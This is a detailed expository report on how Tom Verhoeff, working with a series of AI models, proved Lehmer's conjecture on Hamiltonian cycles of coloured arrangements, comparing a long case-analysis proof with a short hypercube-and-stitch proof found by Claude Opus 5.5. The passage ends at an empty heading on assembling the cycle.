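Verhoeff returned to the open signatures in 2026, this time with AI models, and after about half a year he had a complete but very long proof.

### A computer scientist and a sculptor

Verhoeff was born in 1958 and received a doctorate from Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e) in 1994, according to his VIAF library record, *Verhoeff, Tom, 1958-*. He had worked at the university since 1987, mostly on software engineering. According to his Wolfram Community profile, he directed the 1999 world finals of the main programming contest for university students, and from 1999 to 2007 he chaired the scientific committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a similar contest for school students. Lehmer's problem was a side interest, but IO+ writes that it had occupied him for decades. He also supervised several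 student projects on it.

Anton Bakker, a Dutch sculptor, got Verhoeff to try again. The two are connected through Verhoeff's father, Koos, a professor of computer science in Rotterdam who began designing mathematical sculptures in the early 1980s. *Koos Verhoeff, Tom Verhoeff, Anton Bakker* (2012), a page from Bridges, an annual conference on mathematics and art, credits Bakker with making larger versions of several of these designs. Bakker designs sculptures as paths through the points of a lattice, a regular grid in space. He told 13News Now, in *New sculpture, new perspective at Norfolk Botanical Garden*, that he prefers the title "discoverer" to "artist". He and Tom Verhoeff wrote a 2024 paper about software that searches lattices for interlocking closed paths. One of the results, four linked triangles, became a steel sculpture a metre and a half across.

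In the acknowledgements of the 2026 article, Verhoeff recalls that Bakker challenged him by saying, "Software is done, and I bet mathematics as well." Verhoeff replied that he did not believe it one bit. Two years earlier, AI had still seemed to him like a child at research-level mathematics.

### From GPT-5.2 to Fable 5.1

He also had more recent reasons for doubt. He told IO+ that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was still making very basic mistakes in December 2025. In March 2026 he asked a model, which he has not named, to solve Lehmer's problem on its own and got nothing useful.

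Others were having more success at the time. On 28 February, Knuth reported in *Claude's Cycles* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released three weeks earlier, had solved an open problem about Hamiltonian cycles in networks of one-way lines. Knuth had been working on that problem for several weeks, though, while Lehmer's had been open for sixty years.

Verhoeff's opinion changed with Claude Opus 4.7, but the dates he gives for this do not quite fit together. In the acknowledgements, he dates Bakker's challenge to March, "when Opus 4.7 appeared". But according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic released the model on 16 April, and The Next Web (2026) reported the release the same day. In the IO+ article, Verhoeff dates the failed attempt to March and describes Opus 4.7 as a capable assistant by May. The Dutch version, IO+'s *Hoe deze wiskundige AI zag uitgroeien van knecht tot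 grootmeester* (2026), gives the same two months, so the discrepancy is not a translation error.

The simplest explanation is that the challenge and the failed attempt both came in March, with an older model, and the useful conversations began after 16 April. Verhoeff may also have misremembered the month of the challenge. Opus 4.7 was not yet available in March, so the failure that month is not evidence of what that model could have done alone.

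Opus 4.7 impressed Verhoeff with its "mature" discussion of the mathematics. He then worked with Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, all from Anthropic. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described Opus 4.8 as its next most capable model, so Opus 5 cannot have been out yet. Opus 5 followed on 24 July, the date of Forlini's (2026) report, *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*. Anthropic's *Release notes* date Fable 5.1, the last of the five, to 1 September.

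Verhoeff therefore had five successive models to work with in less than five months, but he describes progress as slow. He does not say which parts of the proof came from which model, or whether the later models were noticeably better at this problem than Opus 4.7.

### Choosing the edges before the cycles

Verhoeff did not publish the long proof, so only its outline is public. The project began with an attempt to merge the separate cycles of his 2017 cover, as Opperman had done in the 2024 thesis. The later approach was to split the arrangements by their last colours and choose the edges for gluing before constructing the cycles that had to contain them.

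The six dancers show why the order matters. Their 84 non-stutters fall into three groups by the colour of the last dancer. If that colour is 2, the five dancers in front have signature (2,2,1). The whole row is a stutter exactly when those five form a stutter, so the group contains 28 non-stutters. The groups that end in 0 and in 1 also contain 28 each. If each group already has a Hamiltonian cycle, two gluings would join the three cycles into one.

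Only a swap of the last two dancers can change the colour at the end. To glue the group ending in 2 to the group ending in 0, we therefore need a pair of edges such as

021102–201102 and 021120–201120.

Both edges swap the first two dancers, and the rows differ only in the order of the last two. The gluing is possible only if the cycle in each group makes this swap in front of its own ending.

There are 15 places where these two groups run side by side in this way. Verhoeff's published article contains a cycle for (2,2,1). We can use it for the group ending in 2, and a copy with the colours renamed (0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0) for the group ending in 0. Eight of the 15 places then lie on both cycles, and any of them will do.

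A proof for all signatures has to guarantee such a place, as with the 2017 cover. In a long row, an arrangement can have dozens of neighbours, but a cycle uses only two of the edges at each arrangement, so it leaves out most edges.

We can avoid this problem by choosing the pair of edges first, and then proving that each group has a Hamiltonian cycle containing its edge. This requires a stronger result for each smaller signature, because its cycle has to pass through a particular edge.

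### How the cases multiply

Suppose we prove the stronger statement by splitting each group again. The edge 021102–201102 then belongs to the smaller group of rows that end in 02. The cycle in that group must contain this edge and a second edge for gluing the group to the rest. The two must differ because gluing removes the edges it uses. If we split once more, the two required edges may end up in the same group or in different ones, and each group needs a further edge for its own gluing. The proof has to handle all of these cases or choose the edges so that most of them never occur.

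Required edges can also conflict. Among the non-stutters of (2,2,1), the arrangement 00121 has only two neighbours, 00211 and 01021, because its third neighbour in the full graph, 00112, is a stutter. Every Hamiltonian cycle must therefore use the edge from 00121 to 01021, and can use only one other edge at 01021. If one gluing requires 01021–10021 and another requires 01021–01201, no Hamiltonian cycle can contain both edges.

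The signatures of the groups vary too. Take eight objects with signature (4,2,2) and fix the last two. Depending on their colours, the six in front have one of four signatures:

| Signature of the first six objects | What was already known | Difficulty when edges are prescribed |
|---|---|---|
| (2,2,2) | Separate cycles cover the non-stutters | Needs a single cycle through the chosen edges |
| (3,2,1) | Hamiltonian cycle | Stachowiak's theorem does not specify its edges |
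| (4,1,1) | Hamiltonian path, no cycle | No choice of edges can produce a cycle |
| (4,2) | Cycle through the non-stutters | Its edges must match those of groups with three colours |

Verhoeff says the long proof had a large case analysis but does not say how many cases it had. Each type of signature may need its own argument, and each argument has to cover the possible positions of the required edges. For example, four types with five positions each would make 20 cases, and there would be more if groups had to be compared two at a time.

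The long proof also relied on several *finite certificates*. Each settles one signature by listing a full route, which a person or a program can check step by step. Proofs often need certificates for short rows, where a general construction may not have enough objects or colours. Verhoeff calls the ones in the long proof sizeable but does not give their lengths. Such lists grow quickly, from 84 entries for a cycle through the non-stutters of (2,2,2) to 2,496 for (2,2,2,2). A proof that needs different edges in different situations may require more than one list for the same signature.

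### Output, checking and the next question

Verhoeff told IO+ that the long proof "was developed in close collaboration with me". He described the work as a cycle in which a model produced output, people checked it, and the result led to a new question for the model.

If a model proposes a rule for constructing cycles in a proof like this, a program can quickly test it on small signatures by checking that each cycle visits every non-stutter exactly once and contains the required edges. A single failure refutes the rule, and the arrangement where it fails may suggest what to ask next. If the rule passes, someone still has to follow the general argument, which takes longer.

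Verhoeff credits TU/e's supercomputer, Spike-1, with making the cycle fast enough to finish the proof. The Dutch IO+ article links its mention of the machine to a November 2024 TU/e news item announcing that the university would be among the first to have Nvidia's newest AI supercomputer. In the acknowledgements, Verhoeff thanks staff at the university's Supercomputing Center for help and for access to the supercomputer.

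The model that ran on Spike-1 was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which wrote and ran programs to check the constructions in the later, published proof. The Claude models did not run there. Opus 4.7, for example, has closed weights, meaning that Anthropic does not release the numbers that make up the model, so a university cannot run its own copy. IO+ quotes Verhoeff on the speed of Spike-1 in its account of the published proof. It is unclear how much Spike-1 contributed to the long proof.

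### A complete proof that stayed unpublished

After some six months, the written proof and its Lean version "came together", as Verhoeff puts it. The Lean version had more than 100,000 lines. Verhoeff writes in the acknowledgements that the written proof was "then" almost 200 pages of dense mathematics. IO+, working from a TU/e press release, reports about 150 pages, which may refer to a different draft.

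A Lean version is especially valuable for a proof this long, which offers many chances to confuse two edges, as Opperman had done. A tired reader might miss such a mistake, but Lean would reject a step that used a guarantee about one edge to show that a different edge was available.

The long proof would have settled Lehmer's conjecture, but Verhoeff's published article contains nothing from it. Soon after the parts of the long proof were assembled, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Bakker suggested asking it for a simple proof from scratch.

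## September 2026: Claude Opus 5.5 starts again and finds a shorter proof

Opus 5.5 received new instructions to find a short and elegant proof, study the failure patterns, and survey untried ways of representing the problem. Verhoeff calls this a "deliberately different brief". He and the earlier models had spent half a year trying to make one approach work, but Opus 5.5 was free to look for another.

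A representation here is a way of describing an arrangement, such as Stachowiak's line-ups of numbered dancers. A poor representation can split one argument into dozens of cases.

Accounts differ on who asked the model for the proof. In the article's acknowledgements, Verhoeff writes that Bakker asked for a simple proof from scratch. IO+, working from the TU/e press release, reports that Verhoeff asked. Baijens (2026), in *AI in de wiskunde*, also names Verhoeff, but summarises the same press release and adds no separate evidence. Both versions may be partly true, since Verhoeff states that he supervised every session. The acknowledgements are the better source because Verhoeff wrote them himself and mentions the request to thank Bakker for it.

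### A row of dominoes

According to the acknowledgements, Opus 5.5 produced a simple proof within a couple of hours. It began by treating an arrangement as a row of dominoes. Every swap either turns over one domino or exchanges objects between two neighbouring dominoes. From 0101, turning dominoes over leads only to 1001, 1010 and 0110. These four arrangements are the square in the graph for (2,2). In general, r mixed dominoes give a *hypercube*, 2^r arrangements connected like the corners of an r-dimensional cube. A stutter has no mixed dominoes, so turning dominoes over doesn't connect it to any other arrangement.

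Ruskey's earlier pairing rule turns over only the first mixed domino in a row, which groups the non-stutters in pairs. Opus 5.5 allowed every mixed domino to turn over, which merges the pairs into larger sets. If every colour count is even, each of these sets has a Hamiltonian cycle. The long proof used a different approach, even though Opus 5.5's step looks small in hindsight and Verhoeff had published the pairing rule and the stutters together in 2017.

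The model tried the idea on small signatures with even colour counts. Hypercubes have long-known Hamiltonian cycles, given by Gray codes for strings of zeros and ones. Joining these cycles gave Hamiltonian cycles of the non-stutter graphs.

A proof for all signatures still had to guarantee suitable edges for every gluing, the step that had caused trouble since 2017. The other core idea, a set of swaps between neighbouring dominoes, deals with this. The swaps connect the hypercubes in a tree, and no arrangement takes part in more than one of them.

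### From the idea to the article

Opus 5.5 developed the two ideas into two theorems, which together cover the open signatures. One is about signatures in which every colour count is even, and the other is about signatures with three or more colours, exactly one of which has an odd count.

Verhoeff writes that this happened in successive "multi-agent rounds". In multi-agent work, several instances of a model take on separate tasks and check one another's results. The rounds included writing the proof and independently recomputing every construction, so that an error in the original calculation would show up as a mismatch.

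The rounds also included *red-teaming*, a term from military exercises and computer security for attacking your own side's work to find its weaknesses. In mathematics, this means looking for an example that breaks one of the steps. The published article contains an example of this sort. One of its lemmas is about arrangements in which the two objects on either side of every border between dominoes match. It states that such an arrangement is the only one of its kind in its hypercube, provided it has at least three colours. With two colours the statement is false. In both

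01|10|01|10 and 10|01|10|01

the objects match at every border, and turning over all four dominoes changes one arrangement into the other. Verhoeff does not say how this exception came to light, but a proof that overlooked it would have contained a false lemma.

The last task he lists is refereeing by hand, or reading the argument critically as a journal reviewer would. He does not say whether people or agents did this, or how many agents and rounds there were.

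It is also unclear whether the first couple of hours produced a complete proof or only the two core ideas. The acknowledgements mention a simple proof in that time, while IO+ mentions only the ideas. The article's own account of the discovery places the ideas in an initial study phase and the two theorems in the rounds that followed.

The finished article presents the proof again in its own notation and comes with about 5,400 lines of Python, another 3,800 lines of tests and a Lean version. Still, all of this took less than a month. Verhoeff used Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, before he had Opus 5.5, and he dated the article 30 September.

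### How independent was the model?

Verhoeff told IO+ that the short proof "was produced autonomously". The caption to his illustration of the dancers describes the division into blocks as an idea the model came up with independently. The Dutch version of the article is slightly more definite than the English one, reporting that he gave the model only the challenge of solving the problem from scratch, not the long proof.

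A comparison of the two proofs supports him. When every colour count is even, the short proof has little in common with what Verhoeff describes of the long one. When one count is odd, the short proof splits the arrangements by their last colour, as the long proof did. But Verhoeff had published this split in 2017, so the model could have known it without seeing the long proof.

The long proof also chooses the edges for gluing before constructing the cycles, while the short proof chooses most of them afterwards. It allows any Hamiltonian cycle in all but one of the groups, finds a usable edge on each of these cycles, and then, where necessary, adjusts the cycle in the remaining group to match.

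The instruction to study "the failure patterns" is harder to reconcile with a completely fresh start. Verhoeff does not say whose failures he means. If he means the model's own, there is no conflict. If he means those of the earlier attempts, someone must have told the model about them, so it received more than the bare challenge. The full prompt and a list of the files the model could open would settle this, but the article contains neither.

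The brief also contained hints about the answer. Its request for a short proof suggested that the conjecture was true, which nobody knew for certain in March. By September, Verhoeff had a long proof. The request for untried representations was also a step in the right direction, although the model still had to find the right one. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement since the failure in March came from the change of model, because the people asking had also learned a good deal since then and may have given better instructions.

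People had also narrowed down the question. In his 2017 reformulation, Verhoeff had already chosen the tips of the spurs, which a solver who knew only Lehmer's version would have had to do first.

Stachowiak's theorem had already dealt with many of the signatures. For example, six objects in three or more colours can have seven different signatures:

(4,1,1), (3,2,1), (2,2,2), (3,1,1,1), (2,2,1,1), (2,1,1,1,1), (1,1,1,1,1,1).

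Only (2,2,2) was still open. The new proof also uses the theorem whenever exactly one count is odd. One of Verhoeff's examples is the signature (4,3,2), which has 1,248 non-stutters. The new theorem for even counts supplies a cycle through 408 of them, and Stachowiak's theorem supplies two cycles that together cover the other 840.

Mathematicians routinely get credit for proofs that rely on published theorems such as Stachowiak's. The earlier results matter here because they show how much of Lehmer's problem was left to solve. Opus 5.5 had to fill a well-defined gap that people who knew the problem well had failed to fill in any simple way.

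On the available evidence, the model worked "independently" in the sense that it found the decisive ideas without the long proof and without a person guiding each step. This does not mean that it chose the problem, worked from Lehmer's question alone or took the proof to publication by itself.

### Who did what

Verhoeff is the article's only named author, although its note on authorship calls him the "lead author". According to the note, the choice of direction and "all mathematical and editorial decisions" were his. He also oversaw each of the sessions and answers for what the article says.

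The phrase "mathematical and editorial decisions" probably refers to Verhoeff's choices about what to ask, which results to accept and how to present them, because Opus 5.5 produced the proof autonomously. The same note credits the model with finding both core ideas and with developing and auditing the proof.

Two other AI systems worked on the project:

- **Aristotle**, from Harmonic, a company that develops AI for mathematics, wrote two Lean packages. One contains the hypercube proof and the other Stachowiak's theorem.
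- **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash**, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, connected the two packages, wrote the Python programs that carry out and test the constructions, and prepared the article.

In IO+'s simpler account, DeepSeek wrote the test programs and Aristotle then wrote the Lean version. But Aristotle's two packages contain about 19,100 lines, only half the total. The other half connects the packages, proves preliminary results and includes part of the project's own library. The authorship note attributes the connections to DeepSeek but does not name an author for the rest of that half.

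It is also unclear who wrote the article's text. Verhoeff states that the text of the main proofs derives from Opus 5.5's version, and he lists preparing the article among DeepSeek's tasks. He doesn't say how much of the final wording is his own.

### New ideas and old ones

Most of the components have precedents in earlier work, which Verhoeff describes in some detail. The proof reuses Ruskey's pairing rule, Stachowiak's gluing and the tree pattern of Conway, Sloane and Wilks. Verhoeff also cites a modern example of the tree pattern in a 2018 paper by Petr Gregor, Torsten Mütze and Jerri Nummenpalo. The back-and-forth cycle through a hypercube has precedents in work by the same three and in Verhoeff's 2017 article. For the family (2k,2,1), the new article supplies the gluing step that his earlier sketch left out.

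Even the hypercubes were already known in algebra, as the sets formed by allowing only a fixed selection of swaps, here the swaps inside dominoes. Verhoeff cites a 2018 paper by Sara Billey and colleagues for the general theory. He counts the division into hypercubes as one of Opus 5.5's two core ideas, but does not list it as new to mathematics. Opus 5.5 discovered that the hypercubes fit Lehmer's problem well, leaving exactly the stutters as single points.

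As far as Verhoeff knows, three parts of the proof are new.

The first is the tree of swaps that connects the hypercubes, and the proof for even colour counts that follows from it. This part works for every such signature without a list of cycles prepared in advance or a computer check.

The proof also uses *shifted stutters* when one count is odd. In 011220, for example, the stutter 1122 stands between two objects of the same colour. The proof inserts an object of the odd-count colour just before the last place. At the resulting arrangement, at most one edge inside its group is unsuitable for the gluing. Every Hamiltonian cycle of the group uses two edges at that arrangement, so at least one of them is suitable.

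This means it is now enough to know that a cycle exists. The remaining new part can therefore use Stachowiak's theorem without finite certificates for the groups the theorem covers.

### The two proofs compared

Verhoeff calls the contrast between one idea about representation and months of case analysis the main methodological lesson of the project.

| | Long proof | Short proof |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | Almost 200 according to Verhoeff, about 150 according to IO+ | Fewer than 30 |
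| Lines of Lean | More than 100,000 | About 37,700 according to Verhoeff, about 35,000 according to IO+ |
| Time | About half a year | Core ideas within hours, finished article in less than a month |
| Method | Split by the last colours and choose the edges for gluing before constructing the cycles | Divide into hypercubes and glue their cycles along a tree; split by the last colour if one count is odd |
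| Cases and lists | Large case analysis and several sizeable certificates | Two explicit cycles, of 28 and 84 arrangements |

The difference is in one respect larger than the page counts show, because many of the short article's pages are history, definitions, appendices or references. The new argument, from its first lemma about hypercube cycles to the main theorem, takes up only about 12 pages.

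The Lean figures are harder to compare because the 37,700 lines include about 8,300 for Stachowiak's theorem, and Verhoeff does not say whether the 100,000 lines for the long proof also included it. Aristotle's package for the hypercube proof has only about 10,800 lines.

Comparing half a year with a couple of hours exaggerates the difference in time, because the half year produced a complete written proof and a Lean version, while the couple of hours produced the core ideas and perhaps a first proof. The finished work took about six months the first time and less than one month the second.

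## The short proof when every colour count is even

The theorem is that the non-stutter graph of a signature has a Hamiltonian cycle whenever there are at least two colours and every colour count is even. It applies to the six dancers, but Verhoeff illustrates the construction with the smaller signature (4,2), which needs only two gluings.

### Three squares and two gluings

Without the stutters 000011, 001100 and 110000, 12 of the 15 arrangements of (4,2) remain. Each of them consists of two mixed dominoes and one double, 00. Turning over a mixed domino leaves the double where it is, so the 12 arrangements form three squares:

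- 00|01|01: 000101, 000110, 001010, 001001
- 01|00|01: 010001, 010010, 100010, 100001
- 01|01|00: 010100, 011000, 101000, 100100

Each list goes once around its square. Two gluings join the three cycles:

```
001001 --- 001010        010010 --- 100010
   |          |             |          |
010001 --- 010010        010100 --- 100100
```

On the left, swapping places two and three leads from 00|01|01 to 01|00|01. On the right, swapping places four and five leads from 01|00|01 to 01|01|00. The gluings remove the four horizontal edges and use the vertical ones instead, which gives the cycle

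001001, 000101, 000110, 001010, 010010, 010100, 011000, 101000, 100100, 100010, 100001, 010001, and back to 001001.

Both gluings remove an edge that ends at 010010, but they don't conflict because they remove different edges. After both gluings, 010010 is adjacent to 001010 and 010100 instead of its two neighbours in the square.

The stutters can now join as spurs. The only neighbour of 000011 is 000101, and the only neighbour of 110000 is 101000, so these neighbours must be the bases of the two spurs. For 001100, the base can be either 001010 or 010100. The result is a closed walk of 18 steps, as with Verhoeff's 2017 construction.

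### Skeletons and hypercubes

A *skeleton* is a list of domino contents, such as 00|01|01, that records which two colours each domino contains but not their order. Arrangements with the same skeleton can differ only in the order of the colours in their mixed dominoes, so each skeleton belongs to exactly one hypercube. The hypercube's dimension is the number of mixed dominoes, which is 2 for the squares above and 0 for a stutter.

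A swap across the border between two dominoes always leads to another hypercube. Suppose the dominoes are ab|cd and we exchange b and c, which have different colours. The left domino now contains a and c instead of a and b, so the skeleton has changed.

A hypercube of dimension 1 is two arrangements joined by a single edge, so it has no cycle to glue. Such hypercubes occur for some signatures, such as (3,2,1), where the skeleton 00|11|02 has only one mixed domino. They cannot occur if every colour count is even. Each double uses two objects of its colour, so the mixed dominoes together contain an even number of objects of every colour. A lone mixed domino would contain exactly one object of each of its two colours, so there cannot be just one. Every non-stutter therefore has at least two mixed dominoes and belongs to a hypercube that has a Hamiltonian cycle.

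The 84 non-stutters of the six dancers form 15 hypercubes:

- nine squares, with one double and two mixed dominoes of the same colours, such as 01|01|22;
- six cubes, with the dominoes 01, 02 and 12 in any order.

The totals agree, since 9 × 4 + 6 × 8 = 84. Joining 15 cycles into one takes 14 gluings.

### Back-and-forth cycles

A Hamiltonian cycle on a square uses all four edges, so the edges needed for gluing in the (4,2) example were certain to be included. In larger hypercubes, the cycle may not include them. It uses only eight of the 12 edges of a cube, and only one edge in five in dimension ten.

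The proof therefore uses cycles that contain every edge in one chosen *direction*. Each mixed domino gives the hypercube one direction, and the edges in that direction are the swaps that turn this domino over. The usual Gray code already has this property. *A Geometric Derivation of the Bitner–Ehrlich–Reingold Loopless Gray Code Algorithm* (2026) lists the digits that it changes in strings of length four, numbering them from 0:

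0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 3, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0.

Digit 0 changes at every other step, eight times in all, so the code uses all eight edges in that direction.

The proof needs a slightly stronger property. For any chosen direction and any edge in another direction, some Hamiltonian cycle must contain that edge and all the edges in the chosen direction. In his article, Verhoeff calls this a boustrophedon cycle, after the way an ox turns at the end of each furrow. This report uses the plainer term "back-and-forth cycle".

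We prove by induction on the dimension that these cycles exist. A square's only cycle contains all its edges, so the claim holds. A larger hypercube consists of two copies of a hypercube with one dimension less, with the edges in the chosen direction connecting matching corners. The further edge lies inside one of the copies. By the induction hypothesis, the smaller hypercube has a Hamiltonian cycle through that edge. We follow this cycle but cross to the other copy at every corner before taking the next step. The walk then uses every edge in the chosen direction, and its other steps alternate between the two copies. Since the smaller cycle has an even number of corners, the walk ends at the corner where it began. We choose the starting copy so that the walk uses the further edge.

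For example, take the cube 02|01|12, choose the direction of its last domino, and require the edge 020121–200121. The first four objects can go around the square 0201, 2001, 2010, 0210. If the last domino turns over at each of these four stops, the cycle is

020112, 020121, 200121, 200112, 201012, 201021, 021021, 021012, and back to 020112.

It contains the required edge between its second and third arrangements.

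Requiring a Hamiltonian cycle to contain more edges soon leads to hard problems. *On the Complexity of Extending Prescribed Linear Forests to Hamiltonian Cycles* (2026) mentions Fink's theorem that any set of edges touching every corner of a hypercube exactly once is part of some Hamiltonian cycle. The edges in one direction form such a set, but the theorem does not let us require another edge as well. For arbitrary sets of required edges, nobody knows how hard it is to decide whether a suitable cycle exists. The gluings in the short proof need only edges that a back-and-forth cycle can provide.

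### Stitches

A gluing needs two parallel edges, one in each hypercube. We can find them by starting from an arrangement that has different colours on the two sides of some border and a mixed domino that does not touch this border. Swapping across the border and turning over the domino affect different places in the row, so we can do them in either order with the same result. The four arrangements we can reach with these two moves form a loop called a *stitch*.

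Two edges of the stitch, one in each of two hypercubes, turn over the same domino. The gluing removes these two parallel edges. The other two edges cross the border and connect the hypercubes. The domino stays mixed throughout, so none of the four arrangements is a stutter. Both drawings for (4,2) are stitches.

A stitch involves at least three dominoes, two beside the border and one to turn over. Rows of four objects have only two dominoes, but (2,2) needs no gluing because its four non-stutters already form a single square.

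We now need a set of stitches that connects the hypercubes in a tree without using any edge twice. Mathematicians had already solved similar problems this way. *On Hamilton cycles in graphs defined by intersecting set systems* (Mütze, 2023) describes the method for the *middle levels problem*, which asks for a Hamiltonian cycle through all strings of 2k + 1 zeros and ones that contain k or k + 1 ones, changing one digit at each step. That graph has no four-edge loops, so the method joins cycles with six-edge loops. *A Short Proof of the Middle Levels Theorem* (Gregor, Mütze and Nummenpalo, 2017) shows that no two of these loops share an edge and that there are enough of them to connect all the cycles. The corresponding step for coloured rows is the central lemma of the new proof.

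### The spanning-tree lemma

The lemma is about swaps across borders. It states that for any signature with an even number of objects, we can choose some of these swaps, which we will call *links*, so that

- the links connect all the hypercubes, including the stutters, in a tree;
- no arrangement belongs to more than one link.

The colour counts in the lemma may be odd, because the proof will apply it to the front part of a row, where some counts are odd although those of the whole row are even.

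For (2,2), the links are 0011–0101 and 1100–1010, the two tails that connect the stutters to the square. The arrangements 0110 and 1001 are *free*, meaning that they belong to no link.

A row of four has only one border, so two links cannot meet there. A row of six has two, and an arrangement such as 010101 has different colours at both. Using both swaps as links would break the second condition.

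The proof is by induction on the number of dominoes. With a single domino, there is only one hypercube, so no links are needed and every arrangement is free. For a longer row, we divide the arrangements into *blocks* by the contents of their last domino. Within each block, the objects before the last domino form a shorter row, and the induction hypothesis provides links for it. Adding the last domino back to these links connects all the hypercubes in the block. We then connect the blocks with a few further links, called *bridges*.

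For example, the signature (3,3) has 20 arrangements, which form seven hypercubes. One is the cube 01|01|01, and the other six are pairs, one for each order of the dominoes 00, 11 and 01. A tree connecting the seven hypercubes has six links.

| Part of the tree | Links in the first four places | Links in the whole row |
|---|---|---|
| Block ending in 00 | 1011–1101 | 101100–110100 |
| Block ending in 11 | 0100–0010 | 010011–001011 |
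| Block ending in 01 or 10 | 1100–1010 | 110001–101001 |
| | 0011–0101 | 001110–010110 |
| Bridge from 00 to 10 | | 011100–011010 |
| Bridge from 11 to 01 | | 100011–100101 |

All 12 arrangements in the last column are different, as the lemma requires.

The hard part is keeping the ends of the bridges away from the copied links. If the last domino is mixed, we can usually do this by reversing that domino in the copied links. The bridge from 00 ends at 011010, whose last domino is 10, so we copy the link 1100–1010 with 01 at the end. The other bridge ends at 100101, so we copy 0011–0101 with 10 at the end.

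We can make these two choices separately because the fourth object is 0 in one case and 1 in the other. A link in the first four places swaps only places two and three, so it never changes the fourth object. In longer rows too, a link in the front part never moves that part's last object.

This doesn't work for a double, which reads the same in both directions. A bridge out of the block ending in 00 has to swap one of these 0s with a 1 in place four, so the front part must be 0111, 1011 or 1101. The copied link 101100–110100 already uses the last two, so the bridge has to start from 0111.

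With three or more colours, the same problem arises in the block that ends in the two lowest-numbered colours, 0 and 1. The bridges from the blocks ending in 02 and 12 reach this block at the same front part, followed by 10 for one bridge and by 01 for the other. For two 2s, a 0 and a 1, for example, these bridges are 2210–2120 and 2201–2021. Both orders of the domino are in use, so turning it over does not help and the front part itself has to be free.

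We therefore also have to prove a third condition by induction, that every colour has a free arrangement ending in it. Suppose 0 occurs at least three times and we need a free arrangement ending in 0. Removing two 0s leaves a shorter row that still contains a 0, so by the induction hypothesis it has a free arrangement ending in 0. If we put 00 back at the end, the result is also free. No copied link uses it, because its front part is free, and no bridge uses it, because the only bridge out of this block starts from a front part that ends in another colour. In the example, 1110 is free for (1,3), so 111000 is free for (3,3). Verhoeff's article covers the other possibilities in five similar cases.

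Every block except the one for 0 and 1 has exactly one bridge of its own, which leads either directly to the block for 0 and 1 or to a block whose own bridge leads there. The bridges therefore connect the blocks in a tree, without loops. The hypercubes inside each block are also connected without loops.

### Families and rung stitches

The lemma provides swaps across borders, but a stitch also needs a mixed domino to turn over. The proof therefore applies the lemma only to the objects in front of the rightmost mixed domino. No link in this front part touches that domino, so it is always available to turn over. If we applied the lemma to the whole row, some links would lead to stutters, which have no mixed domino.

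A hypercube's *rungs* are the edges that turn over its rightmost mixed domino. Two hypercubes belong to the same *family* if their rightmost mixed dominoes contain the same colours and are followed by the same doubles. In the (4,2) example, 00|01|01 and 01|00|01 form one family, and 01|01|00 forms another by itself.

Each link in the front part gives a *rung stitch*. For the family 00|01|01 and 01|00|01, the front part has signature (3,1) and its only link is 0010–0100. Adding 01 or 10 to the end of 0010 and 0100 gives the four arrangements in the left-hand drawing.

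Every rung has the same front part at both ends. If two rung stitches used the same rung, that front part would belong to two links, which the lemma rules out. The rung stitches therefore connect the hypercubes of each family in a tree without using any edge twice.

The six dancers have six families. Three families end in a mixed domino (01, 02 or 12) and contain four hypercubes each. The other three end in a double and contain one square each. Each of the larger families needs three rung stitches, nine in total.

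### Descent and root stitches

Connecting the six families takes five more stitches. Verhoeff's article distinguishes two types. A *descent stitch* starts from a family in which one or more doubles follow the rightmost mixed domino. It swaps an object of this domino with its neighbour in the first double after it, which leads to a family with one fewer double at the end.

A *root stitch* starts from a family whose last domino is mixed but does not contain both 0 and 1. It changes the contents of that domino, and at most two root stitches lead to the family that ends in 0 and 1. For example, a last domino 23 first becomes 02 and then 01.

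| Type | From the family ending in | To the family ending in | Parallel edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | 01, then 22 | 12 | 010122–100122 and 010212–100212 |
| Descent | 02, then 11 | 12 | 020211–200211 and 020121–200121 |
| Descent | 12, then 00 | 02 | 121200–211200 and 121020–211020 |
| Root | 02 | 01 | 021120–201120 and 021210–201210 |
| Root | 12 | 01 | 120021–210021 and 120201–210201 |

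All five stitches swap places four and five and turn over the first domino. (The pair in the top row also served for gluing two cycles of Verhoeff's 2017 cover.)

These stitches exist for every signature with even counts. A descent stitch starts at an arrangement such as 020211, where the rightmost mixed domino and the domino just before it have the same two colours. There are always enough objects for this. The doubles at the end use an even number of each colour, and the rightmost mixed domino uses one object of each of its two colours. This leaves an odd number of each of those two colours, so at least one of each is available for the second mixed domino. Every remaining count is then even, so the rest of the row can consist of doubles.

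Each family except the one ending in 0 and 1 has exactly one descent or root stitch starting from it. Each of these stitches leads closer to that family, so they join the families into a tree. Together with the trees inside the families, the stitches form a single tree on all the hypercubes.

With only two colours, every mixed domino contains 0 and 1, so there are no root stitches. Rung stitches alone are not enough in this case, although Verhoeff's article mistakenly states that they are. The square 01|01|00 in the (4,2) example is a family by itself, and in the article's own drawing a descent stitch connects it, shown above on the right.

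### Why no edge is used twice

Descent and root stitches never turn over the rightmost mixed domino of either hypercube, so they never use a rung and cannot interfere with the rung stitches. They could only interfere with one another, and only if two of them met the same hypercube. That never happens, because the skeleton of a hypercube shows which of these stitches, if any, can meet it. We only need to compare its rightmost mixed domino with the domino just before it:

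- If both contain the same two colours, as in 01|01|22, only a descent stitch can start there.
- If the domino before it is a double of a third colour, as in 02|11|02, only a root stitch can start there.
- If the two dominoes have exactly one colour in common, a stitch of either type may end there, but none can start.

Each family starts only one stitch, so two stitches cannot start in the same hypercube. We work backwards to show that two cannot end in the same hypercube either. The skeleton 01|02|12 ends in two dominoes that share the colour 2, and their other colours are 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Undoing the swap could give 01|01|22, the start of a descent stitch, or 01|22|01, which looks like the start of a root stitch.

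We can tell the two types of stitch apart by the rule for descent stitches. If neither colour of the mixed domino matches the double, a descent stitch always moves the higher-numbered colour to the right. The colours that the two dominoes don't share therefore rise from left to right after a descent stitch, as 0 and 1 do here. After a root stitch they fall, as 2 and 0 do in 02|12|01, where the shared colour is 1. If the left domino is a double, as in 01|00|01, the stitch must have been a descent stitch. Once we know the type, the skeleton determines the starting family, and that family has only one stitch.

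### Assembling the cycle

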